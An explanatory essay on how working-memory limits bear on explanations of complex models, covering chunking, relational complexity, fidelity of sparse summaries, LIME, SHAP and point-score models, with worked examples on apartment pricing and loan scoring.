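# Working-memory limits and whether explanations with few factors help people understand complex models

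## Why would limits on memory make short explanations valuable?

Working memory holds the information a person is currently using, such as the digits of a phone number between reading and dialling. Cowan (2010), in *The Magical Mystery Four*, estimated that its central store holds only three to five meaningful items in young adults. A model is any system that turns many inputs into an output or prediction, such as a regression, a causal diagram or a neural network, and some models have thousands of inputs or more. Many researchers have reasoned from findings like Cowan's that if people can keep only a few things in mind, an explanation of such a model should presumably name only a few things.

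The idea has been most influential in interpretable machine learning, the field that tries to make automated predictions understandable to people. It is plausible, but experiments have found that it holds only in some settings. A model that anyone could work out by hand helps explain why.

### Two formulas for the price of an apartment

Suppose an estate agent prices apartments at $1,000 per square foot plus $50,000 per bathroom. Someone who has read that formula once can work out in their head that an 800-square-foot apartment with two bathrooms would be priced at $900,000. They can also say what a third bathroom would add and see that the formula leaves out the view.

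Now suppose the agent's formula has thirty inputs, including size, bathrooms, floor, maintenance fee, distance to the subway and the age of the boiler, each with its own weight. The arithmetic takes longer but is no harder. Few people, though, could read the list and then say roughly what the formula will give for a particular apartment, or which two apartments it would rank in the wrong order. Both tasks are harder if a lift adds $5,000 on the first floor and $80,000 on the sixth. This is an interaction, meaning that the effect of one factor depends on the value of another, so the reader has to consider the two together.

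A factor is one input, concept or combined variable that an explanation names as a single part. "Condition of the building" could be one factor that stands for six of the agent's thirty inputs. A simplified summary describes a model with fewer parts than the model has, as when the agent tells a client that the price is "mostly size and bathrooms". This summary is sparse, meaning it uses few factors and gives the others zero weight or leaves them out. Its fidelity is how closely its prices match those of the full formula, and its scope is the range of apartments for which the match holds.

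The number of parts in an explanation also depends on the reader. In *The Magical Number Seven* (1956), George Miller described a man learning radiotelegraphic code who at first hears each dit and dah separately, then hears letters, then words, then whole phrases. Miller used the word "chunk" for a group of items that a person has learned to treat as one unit in memory. He argued that immediate memory holds a roughly fixed number of chunks, almost regardless of how much information each one carries. So an experienced real estate agent might hold "pre-war walk-up" as one item, while a newcomer has to hold several facts about the building.

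### The argument in premises

Written out in full, the case for short explanations runs like this:

1. Understanding a model requires using its parts together.
2. People can relate only a few parts at once.
3. A complex model has many more parts than that.
4. People can grasp a summary with few parts as a whole.
5. The summary stays close enough to the model.
6. So the summary improves people's understanding of the model.

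The claim that understanding means using the parts together is closer to a definition than to a finding. It fits a client who wants to know what price the formula will give, since the price depends on every term. It fits less well if the client only wants to know how much another bathroom adds to the price. In a formula that just adds its terms, the client can answer that with one of the thirty weights, which demands little of memory. But no single weight is enough if terms interact, so that the value of another bathroom depends on other features of the house.

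Psychologists have tested at length the claim that people can relate only a few parts at once. They still disagree about the number, and Morra, Patella and Muscella (2024), in *Modelling Working Memory Capacity*, compared models that put it at four units and at seven. For explanations, the kind of failure may matter more than the count. Oberauer (2019), in *Working Memory Capacity Limits Memory for Bindings*, gave people word lists of varying length and tested them on a randomly chosen word. Errors rose with the length of the list. When people were wrong, they mostly gave another word from the same list, and very rarely one that had not been on it. Oberauer concluded that the limit falls on the bindings, the temporary links that tie each item to its place. By analogy, someone reading a price formula might remember that one factor adds $5,000 and another adds $50,000, but mix up which is which.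 However, remembering a word list is a different task from reading a formula that stays on the page, where the reader has less to remember.

Counting a model's parts is often enough to tell whether it has too many. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (Rudin, Chen and colleagues, 2021) discusses COMPAS, a proprietary formula that courts across the United States use to predict reoffending, which could require over 130 variables. That is too many to hold in working memory, even with chunking. For a model with a dozen inputs, the answer is less clear because it depends on what the reader already knows.

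Memory experiments show that people fail when there are too many items. This gives only limited support to the common assumption that readers can grasp a summary with few parts as a whole, because even a few items might be unfamiliar or might combine in a way that nobody finds natural. Only a test with readers can show whether they understand a particular summary.

How closely a summary matches its model is also an empirical question, and someone has to check it for each summary. A small model can predict almost as well as a large one without explaining how the large one works. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) built two formulas for apartment prices on the Upper West Side of New York. One used only square footage and the number of bathrooms (at $350,000 each), the other added six more inputs, and the two were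 almost equally accurate. The small formula was a model in its own right, so the people who saw it saw everything it did. With a summary, the large model still produces the outputs while the reader learns about something smaller. Rudin and colleagues stress this distinction. They report that a very sparse decision tree (a chart of yes-or-no questions that ends in a prediction) with only a couple of variables seems to predict reoffending as well as COMPAS does. That is a reason to replace COMPAS with the tree, but it would be a mistake to read the tree as an account of how COMPAS works.

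### Necessary, but not sufficient

Together, the first three premises support only the conclusion that a person will not grasp an explanation as a whole if it has too many parts for them. This makes small size necessary for that sort of understanding, but the premises don't imply that it is sufficient.

Rudin and colleagues ask whether anyone would call an image classifier interpretable because it used only a few pixels. Such a model would be very sparse, but knowing that it relies on pixel 40,112 would tell a person almost nothing. Rudin and colleagues treat sparsity as one component of interpretability, which usually applies to tables of meaningful variables but not to photographs. The apartment formula would have the same problem if its two inputs were called "component A" and "component B" and nobody could say what they stood for.

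Suzuki and Wang (2026), in *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*, say that an explanation must be short to be interpretable, because people can read and remember only so much text, but that being short is not enough. They want to prove that an explanation people can interpret can never be completely faithful to a good model of a complex environment. To do this, they only need to show that no short explanation is completely faithful, so they don't have to define what else makes an explanation interpretable. Someone who wants to show that a particular short explanation works does have to define what else interpretability requires.

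### How the idea entered machine learning

Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, gave the best-known technical version of the memory argument. He complained that researchers called models interpretable without saying what they meant, and he distinguished several meanings. He called the strictest one simulatability, which means that a person can "contemplate the entire model at once". In practice, he suggested, a person should be able to take the inputs and the model's parameters and work through every calculation in a reasonable time. A person could easily do this with the two-input price formula.

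Lipton admitted that "reasonable" is subjective, but thought human cognition limited enough to keep the ambiguity within a few orders of magnitude. He concluded that if simulatability is the standard, a model's size can matter more than its type, and a compact neural network could be more transparent than a linear formula with a huge number of inputs. This contradicted common opinion, which tended to treat linear formulas, lists of rules and decision trees as inherently interpretable and neural networks as inherently opaque.

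He also noticed that whether a model is too big depends on whether the reader wants to understand one decision or the whole model. A decision tree that asks nine yes-or-no questions on every path can have 512 different endings, which is far too many to take in, but anyone can follow a single case through it in nine steps. Ten years later, *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) still uses the concept of simulatability. It describes simulatability as strictly constrained by the mental effort of tracing a decision path, and caps the depth of ordinary decision trees to keep them simulatable.

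Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, asked about the basic units of an explanation, which they called "cognitive chunks", whereas Lipton had asked about whole models. They hypothesized that several properties of these chunks might matter, including how many there are, what they are (raw inputs, derived concepts or whole examples), whether they build on one another, and how they interact. Like Miller, they also linked chunks to expertise, again as a hypothesis. For example, a clinician may already group autism and ADHD together as developmental disorders, and an expert may prefer a somewhat larger model that confirms what they know to a smaller, more opaque one.

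Their warning about proxies matters just as much for the memory argument. A researcher can count the factors in an explanation without recruiting a single participant, and can instruct a learning algorithm to keep the count low. Rudin and colleagues write the general recipe as a minimisation:

average prediction error + C × (penalty for being hard to interpret)

If the penalty is the number of factors, a larger C gives a shorter model, but the expression doesn't specify how short is short enough. Doshi-Velez and Kim thought proxies like the number of factors were most appropriate for judging explanations once other work, such as experiments with people, had validated them. They said proxies may also be appropriate when a method is still immature or when experiments on people would be unethical.

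In *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (2019), Lage, Chen and colleagues cited Miller's seven items as a reason to expect some capacity limit on explanations. They pointed out that the letters CIAFBINSA are easy to remember once a reader sees CIA, FBI and NSA in them. They also noted that hardly anyone would find a decision tree with 5,000 nodes as interpretable as one with five. But that doesn't settle whether a designer should reduce the number of nodes or the length of the paths, and they argued that experiments are needed to answer questions like "how sparse?"

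### Four things that "understanding" can mean

In experiments, "understanding" can mean at least four different things. The apartment study by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues is a useful guide to them because it measured versions of all four in the same people.

The most direct measure of understanding is how well a person can predict the model's output for a given input. This prediction is called a simulation. Participants saw an apartment and guessed what price the model would give. If the model's price is *m* and the guess is *g*, the simulation error is |*m* − *g*|. This error doesn't depend on whether the model's price is accurate.

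This use of the word differs a little from Lipton's. He applied it to models that a person can work through, while later researchers often apply it to explanations that help someone predict a model's outputs on new cases. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) examines tests in which a language model makes the predictions instead of a person. Such tests are cheaper to run, but they can provide little evidence about an argument that rests on human working memory.

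Making better decisions with the model is a separate matter. After seeing the model's price *m*, participants estimated what the apartment sold for. If *p* is a participant's estimate and *a* is the actual sale price, |*a* − *p*| measures how good the decision was and |*m* − *p*| measures how far the person departed from the model. Suppose the model gives $1.2 million, a participant estimates $1.15 million, and the apartment sold for $1 million. Her estimate is $50,000 from the model's and $150,000 from the sale price. Departing from the model made her estimate more accurate in this case, but it would have made it less accurate if the model had been right.

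That is why researchers look separately at whether people notice the model's errors. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues included an invented apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms, which both formulas priced far too high because each bathroom added $350,000. A participant who stayed close to that price showed over-reliance, which means following a model's output when it is wrong. A person who marks down every price will also mark down this one without noticing anything odd, so it makes sense to compare this result with the same person's behaviour on ordinary apartments. Noticing errors also takes knowledge that no explanation of the model contains. In *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems*, Narayanan, Chen and colleagues (2018) distinguished tasks that a person can do from the explanation alone, such as checking that an output follows from the stated rules,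 from tasks that also require facts about the world. Spotting a mistake is the second kind of task, because the person has to know that one-bedroom apartments rarely have three bathrooms.

Finally, people can feel that they understand. Participants in the apartment study rated on a five-point scale how confident they were in their guess at the model's price, and Lage and colleagues asked people how easy each explanation was to use before telling them whether they had answered correctly. Such ratings are easy to collect, but Narayanan and colleagues cautioned that researchers must separate what people think they know from what they know. In support of this, *Evaluating Explainable AI* (2020) reports tests of five explanation methods in which users' ratings of an explanation's quality did not predict how much it helped them simulate the model.

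Better prediction also did not come with better results on the other measures. In the first apartment experiment, participants who saw the two-input formula with its weights were the best at predicting its prices, but they followed those prices no more closely than people who saw an eight-input formula with hidden weights followed theirs. On the apartment with three bathrooms, people who could see the weights corrected the inflated price less than people who could not, whether the formula had two inputs or eight.

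## How many factors can a person relate at once?

The argument for short explanations assumes that people can relate only a few parts at once. Writers who give a number usually say seven or four. Both numbers come mainly from experiments in which people repeated lists of digits or words, which is not much like working out how the parts of a model combine. Fewer experiments have tested how many variables people can combine, but these are more relevant to explanations.

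### Where seven came from

In 1956 Miller compared two limits that both happen to fall near seven. One is how finely people can judge a single quality. In a study by Pollack, listeners heard tones one at a time and gave each a number. They never confused two or three tones and rarely confused four, but with five or more they often made mistakes. Miller measured the limit in bits, where one bit is the information needed to choose between two equally likely options. However many tones Pollack used, his listeners conveyed at most about 2.5 bits per tone, enough to tell about six tones apart. Miller found similar limits for loudness, saltiness, the size of squares and several other qualities, with an average of about 6.5 categories.

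The second limit is on immediate memory, where a person hears a list and repeats it straight away. People can repeat about seven decimal digits, which carry about 23 bits in total, or 3.3 bits each. Miller at first expected that the amount of information would set this limit too. If it did, people should be able to repeat only two or three words picked at random from a list of a thousand, because each word carries about 10 bits. In an experiment by Hayes, people repeated about five such words, but only about nine binary digits, which carry one bit each. Miller concluded that the number of chunks limits immediate memory, while the amount of information limits judgements of a single quality.

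Miller therefore called it "a fundamental mistake" to treat the two limits as aspects of a single process. He suspected that the other sevens he had collected, from rating scales to the wonders of the world, were "only a pernicious, Pythagorean coincidence". His paper made seven famous, but he offered it only as a rough figure for how long a list people can repeat.

### Why Cowan's number is smaller

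Cowan's estimate of three to five chunks comes from *The magical number 4 in short-term memory* (2001). He thought people can repeat seven digits because they have ways of recalling more than they can keep in mind at once.

Silent rehearsal can make people seem to hold more items in attention than they do. Cowan gives the example of someone who recalls eight items by silently repeating five of them while holding the other three in attention. An experimenter who counts the answers will record a span of eight, even though the person was attending to only three.

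Grouping has a similar effect. Miller described how Sidney Smith practiced translating strings of 0s and 1s into larger digits until he could repeat about forty binary digits in a row. If each larger digit stood for four or five binary digits, he was remembering only eight or ten larger digits.

To measure the underlying limit, experimenters have to stop people from rehearsing and grouping the items. They can block rehearsal by making people repeat one word aloud while the list is presented. To prevent grouping, they can show a large array of items too briefly for anyone to organise it, or draw people's attention elsewhere until the items have gone. The items also need to be familiar and unrelated. Cowan excluded nonsense words because a person may have to store each one as several syllables, and he would count salt and pepper as one chunk because people already associate them strongly.

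Chen and Cowan (2008), in *Core verbal working-memory capacity*, used this approach with chunks they created themselves. They taught people arbitrary pairs of words, such as "desk" and "ball", until each pair worked as a unit. Then they gave people lists of learned pairs or single words, and had them repeat the word "the" throughout. People recalled about three units regardless of the length of the list or whether the units were single words or pairs, so someone who recalled three pairs recalled six words.

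The result was different when people could rehearse. *Colors, characters, locations, and shapes* describes an earlier experiment by Chen and Cowan in which people had to recall words in their exact order. They did about as well with eight single words as with four learned pairs, so the limit seemed to depend on the number of words rather than chunks, presumably because each word takes time to rehearse. Estimates of three, four and seven can all be correct, depending on what people are allowed to do with the list.

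### Slots or a shared resource

Psychologists also disagree about what kind of limit this is. Some think working memory has a fixed number of slots, each holding one item, and that once the slots are full, a person keeps nothing about further items and has to guess. Live Science's *Mind's Limit Found* reports a test of a mathematical model built on this assumption. According to Cowan, who worked on the study, a single value for capacity accounted for the results across its different trials.

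Others think of capacity as a resource that a person can divide among any number of items, so that each extra item makes the memory of all the others less precise. They can point out that people remember more items of some kinds than of others. *The Relation Between Memory Speed and Capacity* cites estimates of four to five for colours but only one to two for shaded cubes, and of about eight for digits but close to six for concrete words. A fixed set of slots does not easily explain why people would remember four colours but only one or two cubes. Defenders of slots reply that shaded cubes look alike, so a person may remember a cube and still fail to notice when a similar one replaces it. Morra and colleagues describe a widely shared position between the two, in which attention is a limited resource that can keep only a finite number of chunks active.

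These theories have different implications for designing short explanations. If people have four slots, a fifth factor might be lost without harming the other four, and it would make sense to aim for four. If they divide a resource, each added factor weakens their grasp of the others, with no threshold where this begins. Miller's review includes a result of the second kind, though for judgement rather than memory. People who tasted solutions of salt alone conveyed 1.9 bits about saltiness. With salt and sugar together they conveyed 2.3 bits in total, when two independent judgements might have given about 3.8. They conveyed slightly more overall but judged each taste less precisely.

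Oberauer's finding about bindings doesn't seem to depend on whether memory is all-or-nothing or a matter of strength. Oberauer analysed the errors in his word-list experiments with a model of each kind and concluded that longer lists harm the bindings but not memory for the words themselves.

### Counting what a person has to relate

Repeating a list and relating its items are different tasks. Halford, Wilson and Phillips (1998), in *Processing capacity defined by relational complexity*, illustrate this with the sentence "The boy the girl the man saw met slept." It has only nine easy words, but most readers can't say who did what. (The man saw the girl, the girl met the boy, and the boy slept.) Readers can't identify the subject of any one verb without working out the whole sentence.

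Halford and colleagues proposed measuring such tasks by their relational complexity, the number of interacting variables that a person has to consider together. Their example is choosing a restaurant. If the choice depends only on how much money a person has, the relation has two variables, the money and the restaurant. If people also spend more on important occasions, and importance makes more difference when they have plenty of money, the relation has three variables, and nobody can state the effect of importance without mentioning money. If hunger also makes people spend more, but only when they aren't really poor, the relation has four variables.

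They suggested that adults can process about one four-variable relation at a time, and called this a soft limit. The four variables include the outcome. In the restaurant example, they are three factors and the restaurant that those factors jointly determine, so the limit on interacting factors is about three.

The complexity of a task is the complexity of its hardest step, so a long task can still be easy. Counting the peas in a box may take hundreds of steps, but each step is easy. People therefore cope with large problems by breaking them into smaller ones that they can do in turn. They can also merge variables, although merging loses information. For example, price per square foot combines an apartment's price and size into one number, which makes neighbourhoods easier to compare. But a person who knows only that number can't tell whether an apartment is large and expensive or small and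 cheap.

Educational psychologists have a similar idea in cognitive load theory, which John Sweller developed to explain how a task's demands on working memory affect learning. Sweller uses the term "element interactivity" for the degree to which parts of the material make sense only in relation to each other. Fifty foreign words have low interactivity because a student can learn each word without the others. The list takes a long time to learn, but the student never has to think about all fifty words at once.

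Halford and colleagues discuss a puzzle of Sweller's. If five days after the day before yesterday is Friday, what day is tomorrow? The puzzle is frustrating even though everyone knows the days of the week. The day before yesterday is two days back, and five days after that is three days from now. If that day is Friday, today is Tuesday and tomorrow is Wednesday. Each step is trivial on its own, but a person has to understand how the parts relate before they can separate them.

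Cognitive load theorists also distinguish between load caused by the material itself and load caused by poor presentation. Clearer wording can remove the second kind but does much less to reduce the first, because a reader who is told about four interacting factors still has to relate all four.

### An experiment with interactions

Halford, Rosemary Baker, Julie McCredden and John Bain tested the limit in *How many variables can humans process?* (2005). They asked people to interpret bar graphs of statistical interactions, because an interaction is hard to understand one variable at a time. The graphs showed made-up data on everyday topics, such as which cakes people prefer, and each variable had two values, such as fresh or frozen.

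The following ratings are invented, but they show what such a problem involves.

| Cake | Fresh | Frozen | Preference for fresh |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain chocolate | 6 | 5 | 1 |
| Plain carrot | 8 | 4 | 4 |
| Iced chocolate | 7 | 5 | 2 |
| Iced carrot | 7 | 4 | 3 |

The two plain cakes show a two-way interaction. People prefer fresh cake to frozen by 1 point for chocolate and by 4 points for carrot. To check that the preference for fresh cake is stronger for carrot than for chocolate, a reader has to find both differences and compare them.

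All four cakes together show a three-way interaction. Going from chocolate to carrot raises the preference for fresh cake by 3 points for plain cakes but by only 1 point for iced ones, so the reader has to compare two changes in a difference. A four-way interaction might add whether the cake is rich or low-fat. The reader would then have to say how the contrast between plain and iced cakes differs between rich and low-fat ones.

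The participants were 30 academic staff and graduate students in psychology and computer science, all experienced in interpreting this sort of data. For each problem, they saw a set of graphs and had to complete a partial description to match them. The researchers timed them and asked how confident they were in each answer.

Problems with more variables also have more bars, so participants might have done worse because they had more to look at. To control for this, the researchers compared a three-way problem, which has eight bars, with a pair of two-way problems that had eight bars in total. They compared four-way problems with pairs of three-way problems in the same way, and kept the amount of text about equal.

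Participants were significantly slower and less accurate on four-way interactions than on three-way ones. On five-way interactions they did no better than chance. *How Much Can Your Mind Keep Track Of?* (2005), a news account of the study, reports that their confidence also fell. University of Queensland's *How much information is too much information?* (2005) quotes one participant on the four-way problems: "Everything fell apart and I had to go back." Halford and colleagues concluded that a structure of four variables is at the limit of what people can process.

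A four-way interaction has four factors and an outcome, which makes five variables, one more than the 1998 limit. But the researchers had worded the descriptions so that people would treat the lowest-level difference, such as the preference for fresh cake over frozen, as a single thing. That merges the outcome with one of the factors and reduces the total to four. So the number of factors that fit within the limit may depend on whether the reader can easily think of two variables as one.

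The experiment is better evidence about explanations than a memory test is, because the graphs accompanied the descriptions and participants didn't have to memorise the height of every bar. They still failed when they had to relate too many variables. They were also experienced with such data, so there is little reason to expect a loan applicant or a patient to do better.

This is a single study of 30 people with one unusual kind of problem. A description of a four-way interaction contains comparisons within comparisons, so some of the difficulty may have come from the language. The graphs may also have contributed. In a doctoral thesis with seven experiments, Nadia Ali found that a graph's format affected how well undergraduates understood even two-way interactions. A participant with a pencil could have worked out a four-way interaction by subtracting bars in pairs and writing down the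 results. The study therefore supports a limit of roughly four variables for people working in their heads, but that number might change with a better display.

Halford also said that some people become unable to continue when they pass the limit. He considered it more serious that a worker under time pressure may simplify the task by leaving something out, and therefore make the wrong decision. A reader who faces an explanation with too many interacting factors could likewise reduce it to a simpler summary that nobody has checked.

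### Does the limit tell designers how long a list should be?

People who design explanations still appeal to these numbers. Karolczak and Stefanowski (2026), in *Overlooked and Underutilized*, discuss models that make predictions from tables of data, such as medical or credit records. They object to explanations that rank dozens of features by importance, and also to showing users a typical record in full. If the record has 500 columns, they say, users must read and evaluate the variables one by one, "rapidly exceeding the 7±2 limit of working memory". They treat Miller's number as a limit on how much a person can usefully read, though they don't set a maximum length.

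However, the memory limit is less of a problem when people read the variables one after another. Suppose for now that the estate agent's formula, printed on a page, simply adds up a contribution from each of its thirty inputs. To find which input contributed most to a price, a client can go down the list and remember only the largest contribution so far. Calculating the total requires only a running sum and the next entry. Both tasks get more tedious as the list grows, but the client never has to hold even seven things in mind at once.

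Cowan's number doesn't transfer to a printed list either, because his rules for measuring capacity exclude two situations that readers of an explanation are often in. He excluded experiments in which the items stay visible during recall, because people can report what they have in mind and then look again. He also excluded tasks in which people have to store intermediate results, since these take up some of the same capacity. Readers can look back at the page, so they may cope with many more than four entries, but they may have room for fewer than four when they have to work something out from those entries.

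Halford's limit applies more directly, but to the number of interacting factors rather than the number of lines. Suppose another agent's summary has only four lines, and the value of a terrace depends on the floor, which way it faces and whether a taller building stands opposite. If all four factors interact, a client trying to understand their combined effect is already at Halford's limit. This summary could be harder to understand than the list of thirty separate terms. A designer who cut that list to seven because of Miller would have measured the wrong thing, and might have removed information that the client could easily have used.

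Karolczak and Stefanowski could still be right that 500 columns are too many. Hardly anyone has the time or patience to read them all, and a person who skims will probably miss things. But these are problems of effort and attention that grow with every column, and the memory experiments give no reason to think they become serious at seven.

Karolczak and Stefanowski's remedy is closer to what the psychology supports. They want explanations to use "prototypical parts", small groups of related features that stand for a recognisable concept. They say that presenting features in such a group creates a single cognitive unit. But Cowan defines a chunk as a set of concepts already strongly associated in a person's long-term memory, and Chen and Cowan had to teach people their word pairs before the pairs worked as units. People can form new groups as they read, but Cowan expected these to hold only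 about four items, because the person has to keep all of them in attention while linking them. So a patient who reads "fast pulse", "low blood pressure" and "pale skin" inside one box may still have three things to relate, even if a doctor recognises them together as shock.

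## What is lost when a complex model is reduced to a few factors?

A designer can produce an explanation with only a few factors in three ways. They can build a small model instead of a complex one, though it might predict the world less accurately. They can keep the complex model and describe it with a summary that names only some of its inputs, though the summary might not match the model. Or they can combine many inputs into a few new factors, like the "condition of the building" that stood for six facts about an apartment, but this hides differences between the combined inputs.

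### Measuring the loss

Most of these methods look for the *g* that makes this quantity as small as possible:

L(*f*, *g*) + λΩ(*g*)

Here *f* is the complex model and *g* is the summary. L measures how much their outputs disagree. Ω measures the size of the summary, usually by counting its factors, and λ sets how heavily size counts, like C in the formula from Rudin and colleagues. Their formula is for building a small model from the start, with no *f* to match, so L there measures errors about the world. In a summary, L measures only errors about the model, so a summary that perfectly matches a bad model has an L of zero.

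Fidelity is high when L is low. If the outputs are numbers, L is often the average squared difference between *f* and *g*, and then a natural definition is:

fidelity = 1 − L(*f*, *g*) / (variance of *f*)

The summary's R², measured against the model's outputs, equals 1 if the summary always matches the model and 0 if it does no better than giving the model's average output every time. For yes-or-no decisions, researchers often just report the share of cases in which the two agree.

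### Three small models

Suppose a lender scores applicants on ten yes-or-no questions. Half of all applicants answer yes to each question, and the answers are independent. A yes to the first question earns 10 points, a yes to the second earns 8, and a yes to each of the other eight earns 1. Scores run from 0 to 26 and average 13.

A question worth *w* points adds *w*²/4 to the variance of the score. The total variance is (100 + 64 + 8)/4 = 43, and the first two questions account for (100 + 64)/4 = 41 of it. The best summary that uses only those two questions adds their points and then adds 4, the average total from the rest. Its fidelity is 41/43, or about 95%.

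Even so, the actual scores of two applicants with the same summary score can differ by 8 points, as much as the second question is worth. The summary can also rank people in the wrong order. Ann answers yes to only the first question, so she scores 10, but her summary score is 14. Ben answers yes to every question except the first, so he scores 16, but his summary score is 12. Cases this extreme are rare, because only one applicant in 128 gives the same answer to all eight minor questions.

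Mistakes are more common once the lender turns the score into a decision. If the lender approves everyone with at least 14 points, the summary gives the wrong decision for about 13% of applicants, so its fidelity is 95% by one measure and 87% by another. Its errors are concentrated among applicants who answer yes only to the first of the two major questions. The summary predicts approval for all of them, but the lender refuses 36%. It is always right about applicants who give the same answer to both questions.

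A second lender gives one point for each of the ten questions. Any two questions account for only 20% of the variance, and any nine for only 90%. A two-question summary makes errors of the same size as before, because it again leaves out eight one-point questions, but those questions now make up most of the score. A single new factor, the number of yes answers, reproduces the score exactly, so combining inputs works far better here than leaving some out.

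A third lender asks two questions and approves applicants who answer yes to exactly one of them, a rule called an exclusive-or. Half of the people who answer yes to the first question get a loan, and so do half of those who answer no. The same is true of the second question, so neither has any average effect on its own. A summary that names only one question has a fidelity of zero, and so does one that names both and adds up their separate effects. But a summary that states how the two combine is perfectly faithful and still short. A method that examines inputs one at a time would discard both questions, even though the model is easy to understand.

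Koriche and Bounia (2026), in *Learning Global Probabilistic Explanations*, found that a common method for choosing a few inputs to explain a model can miss inputs that matter only in combination. They looked for the few inputs that best settle a model's decision, and measured the error as the chance that two random cases that match on those inputs get different decisions. This equals half the variance that the inputs leave unexplained, if the two decisions count as +1 and −1. In one test, the output depended on whether the number of yeses among certain inputs was odd or even (a generalised exclusive-or), and they hid those inputs among others. The common method, which repeatedly adds whichever input helps most, found the best set in only 7 of 120 runs with two or more hidden inputs. Their own method, which looks for joint effects, found it every time.

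They also trained small neural networks on real data and found the best three inputs for each. With no inputs, the error could be at most 50%.

| What the network predicts | Number of inputs | Error with the best three |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffending | 13 | 14% |
| Breast cancer | 8 | 14% |
| Whether a mushroom is poisonous | 20 | 24% |
| Credit risk | 20 | 25% |
| The result of a tic-tac-toe game | 9 | 33% |

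Tic-tac-toe has the worst result, probably because a win depends on three squares in a line and no single square is very informative. The figures are only a rough guide to other models, since Koriche and Bounia reduced every input to two values and treated the inputs as independent, which real inputs rarely are.

### Building a small model from the start

*Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) describes a point score for predicting whether someone will be arrested within three years of release from prison. An algorithm called RiskSLIM produced the score from data. It considers many yes-or-no facts about each person and can give each fact a whole number of points from −10 to 10. It searches for the points that minimise the prediction error plus λ times the number of facts with nonzero points. Rudin explains λ with a similar objective that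 counts wrong predictions, where a λ of 0.01 means the algorithm uses another fact only if that lowers the error rate by at least one percentage point.

The resulting score has five terms, three about prior arrests and two about age. A 20-year-old with two prior arrests, neither for breaking a local ordinance, gets one point for the arrests and one for age. A table converts these two points into a risk of 73.1%. A 45-year-old with the same record gets one point for the arrests and loses one for age, which leaves zero points and a risk of 26.9%.

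Readers see the whole model, as with the two-input apartment formula. The score may be less accurate than a larger model, and anyone with new data can check this by comparing the two. Finding the best small model is hard because the number of candidates is enormous. Rudin reports that a collaborator spent months trying to build a medical score by hand, adding, removing and rounding variables, before RiskSLIM helped him.

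### Summarising a model afterwards

LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?*, is one of the most widely used ways to summarise a model that already exists. It explains a single prediction by testing how the model responds to altered versions of the same input. For a model that classifies texts, it works like this:

1. List the words in the text.
2. Make many copies of the text, each with a random selection of words deleted.
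3. Run the model on every copy.
4. Give more weight to copies that are closer to the original.
5. Pick at most *K* words that best account for the outputs, and fit a weight to each.

The user sees a few words with a weight beside each one. In the objective, L is the weighted squared difference between the outputs of this small formula and the model, and Ω is zero for up to *K* words and infinite for more. Ribeiro and colleagues thought *K* could be as large as the user can handle. But they used a constant value and left other values to future work, so the method doesn't establish how many factors people can cope with.

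The best example in the LIME paper is a classifier that sorted messages into those about Christianity and those about atheism. It was right on 94% of the messages held back for testing. LIME showed that for one message the classifier relied on words such as "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were in the atheism group. Here a few words were enough to reveal a fault that the accuracy figure did not show.

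Reducing a complex model to a few factors narrows the scope of the explanation. For example, the third lender refused an applicant because she answered yes to both of its questions. Changing either answer would get her the loan, so a formula fitted closely around her case gives both yeses a negative weight. This is correct for either change alone, but it also implies that changing both answers would help even more, when in fact the lender would refuse her again. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that if a model is highly non-linear even close to the case being explained, there may be no faithful explanation of this kind. They suggest estimating the fidelity of each explanation and showing it to the user.

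Another problem is that the copies are random, so a second run uses different ones and may produce different weights. Ribeiro and colleagues considered LIME fairly robust to this. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) disputes that and lists the sampling among several sources of uncertainty that LIME users should not overlook.

LIME belongs to a family of methods that simulate the removal of inputs and measure what changes. *Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) identified 26 of them. They differ in how they remove an input (for example, by replacing it with a neutral value or averaging over its possible values), which aspect of the model's behaviour they track, and how they turn the results into a score for each input. SHAP, a popular member of the family, scores each input by its Shapley value, a concept from game theory. To find this value, one reveals the inputs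 one at a time, notes how much the expected output changes when the input in question is revealed, and averages that change over every possible order.

Shapley values add up to the difference between a case's score and the average score, but a list of the top few does not. Ann scored 10 with the first lender, 3 below the average of 13. Her Shapley values are +5 for the first question, −4 for the second and −0.5 for each of the other eight. If she sees only the top two, she could reasonably think that she scored 1 point above average, because the other eight values add up to −4. Adding the line "everything else: −4" would correct this.

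Even the full list leaves out interactions between factors. The third lender refused the applicant with two yeses. If approval counts as 1 and refusal as 0, revealing one of her answers leaves the expected output at 0.5, and then revealing the other lowers it to 0, so each answer has a Shapley value of −0.25. With a lender whose score starts at 1 and falls by 0.5 for every yes, she would also get 0, the average would also be 0.5, and each answer would also get −0.25. But changing one answer would raise her output to 1 with the third lender and only to 0.5 with the other.

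### Combining inputs into new factors

Statisticians have long used principal components to replace many inputs with a few. They first rescale the inputs so that each has the same variance. The first component is the weighted sum of inputs that varies most from case to case. The second is the weighted sum that varies most among those uncorrelated with the first, and so on for as many components as they want to keep.

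If six facts about a building tend to be good or bad together, one component can carry most of the information in all six. If the inputs are independent, like the first lender's ten questions, no component carries more than a tenth of the variance, so the method doesn't reduce the number of factors needed. Principal components also summarise only the inputs and ignore *f*, so the method would treat the lender's 10-point question just like a 1-point question. And a weighted sum of thirty inputs may not correspond to anything people have a word for.

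Other researchers therefore start with words and look for what corresponds to them in the model. In *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models*, Canizales, Gopinath and colleagues (2026) explained image classifiers in terms of concepts such as "harbour" and "forest". A classifier turns each image into a long list of numbers before it assigns a label. Canizales and colleagues used CLIP, a model trained on images and their captions, to find the direction in those numbers that corresponds to each concept. They could then erase a concept by removing its direction, and check whether the label changed. They looked for the smallest sets of concepts that keep the label when all the others are erased, and the smallest sets whose erasure changes it.

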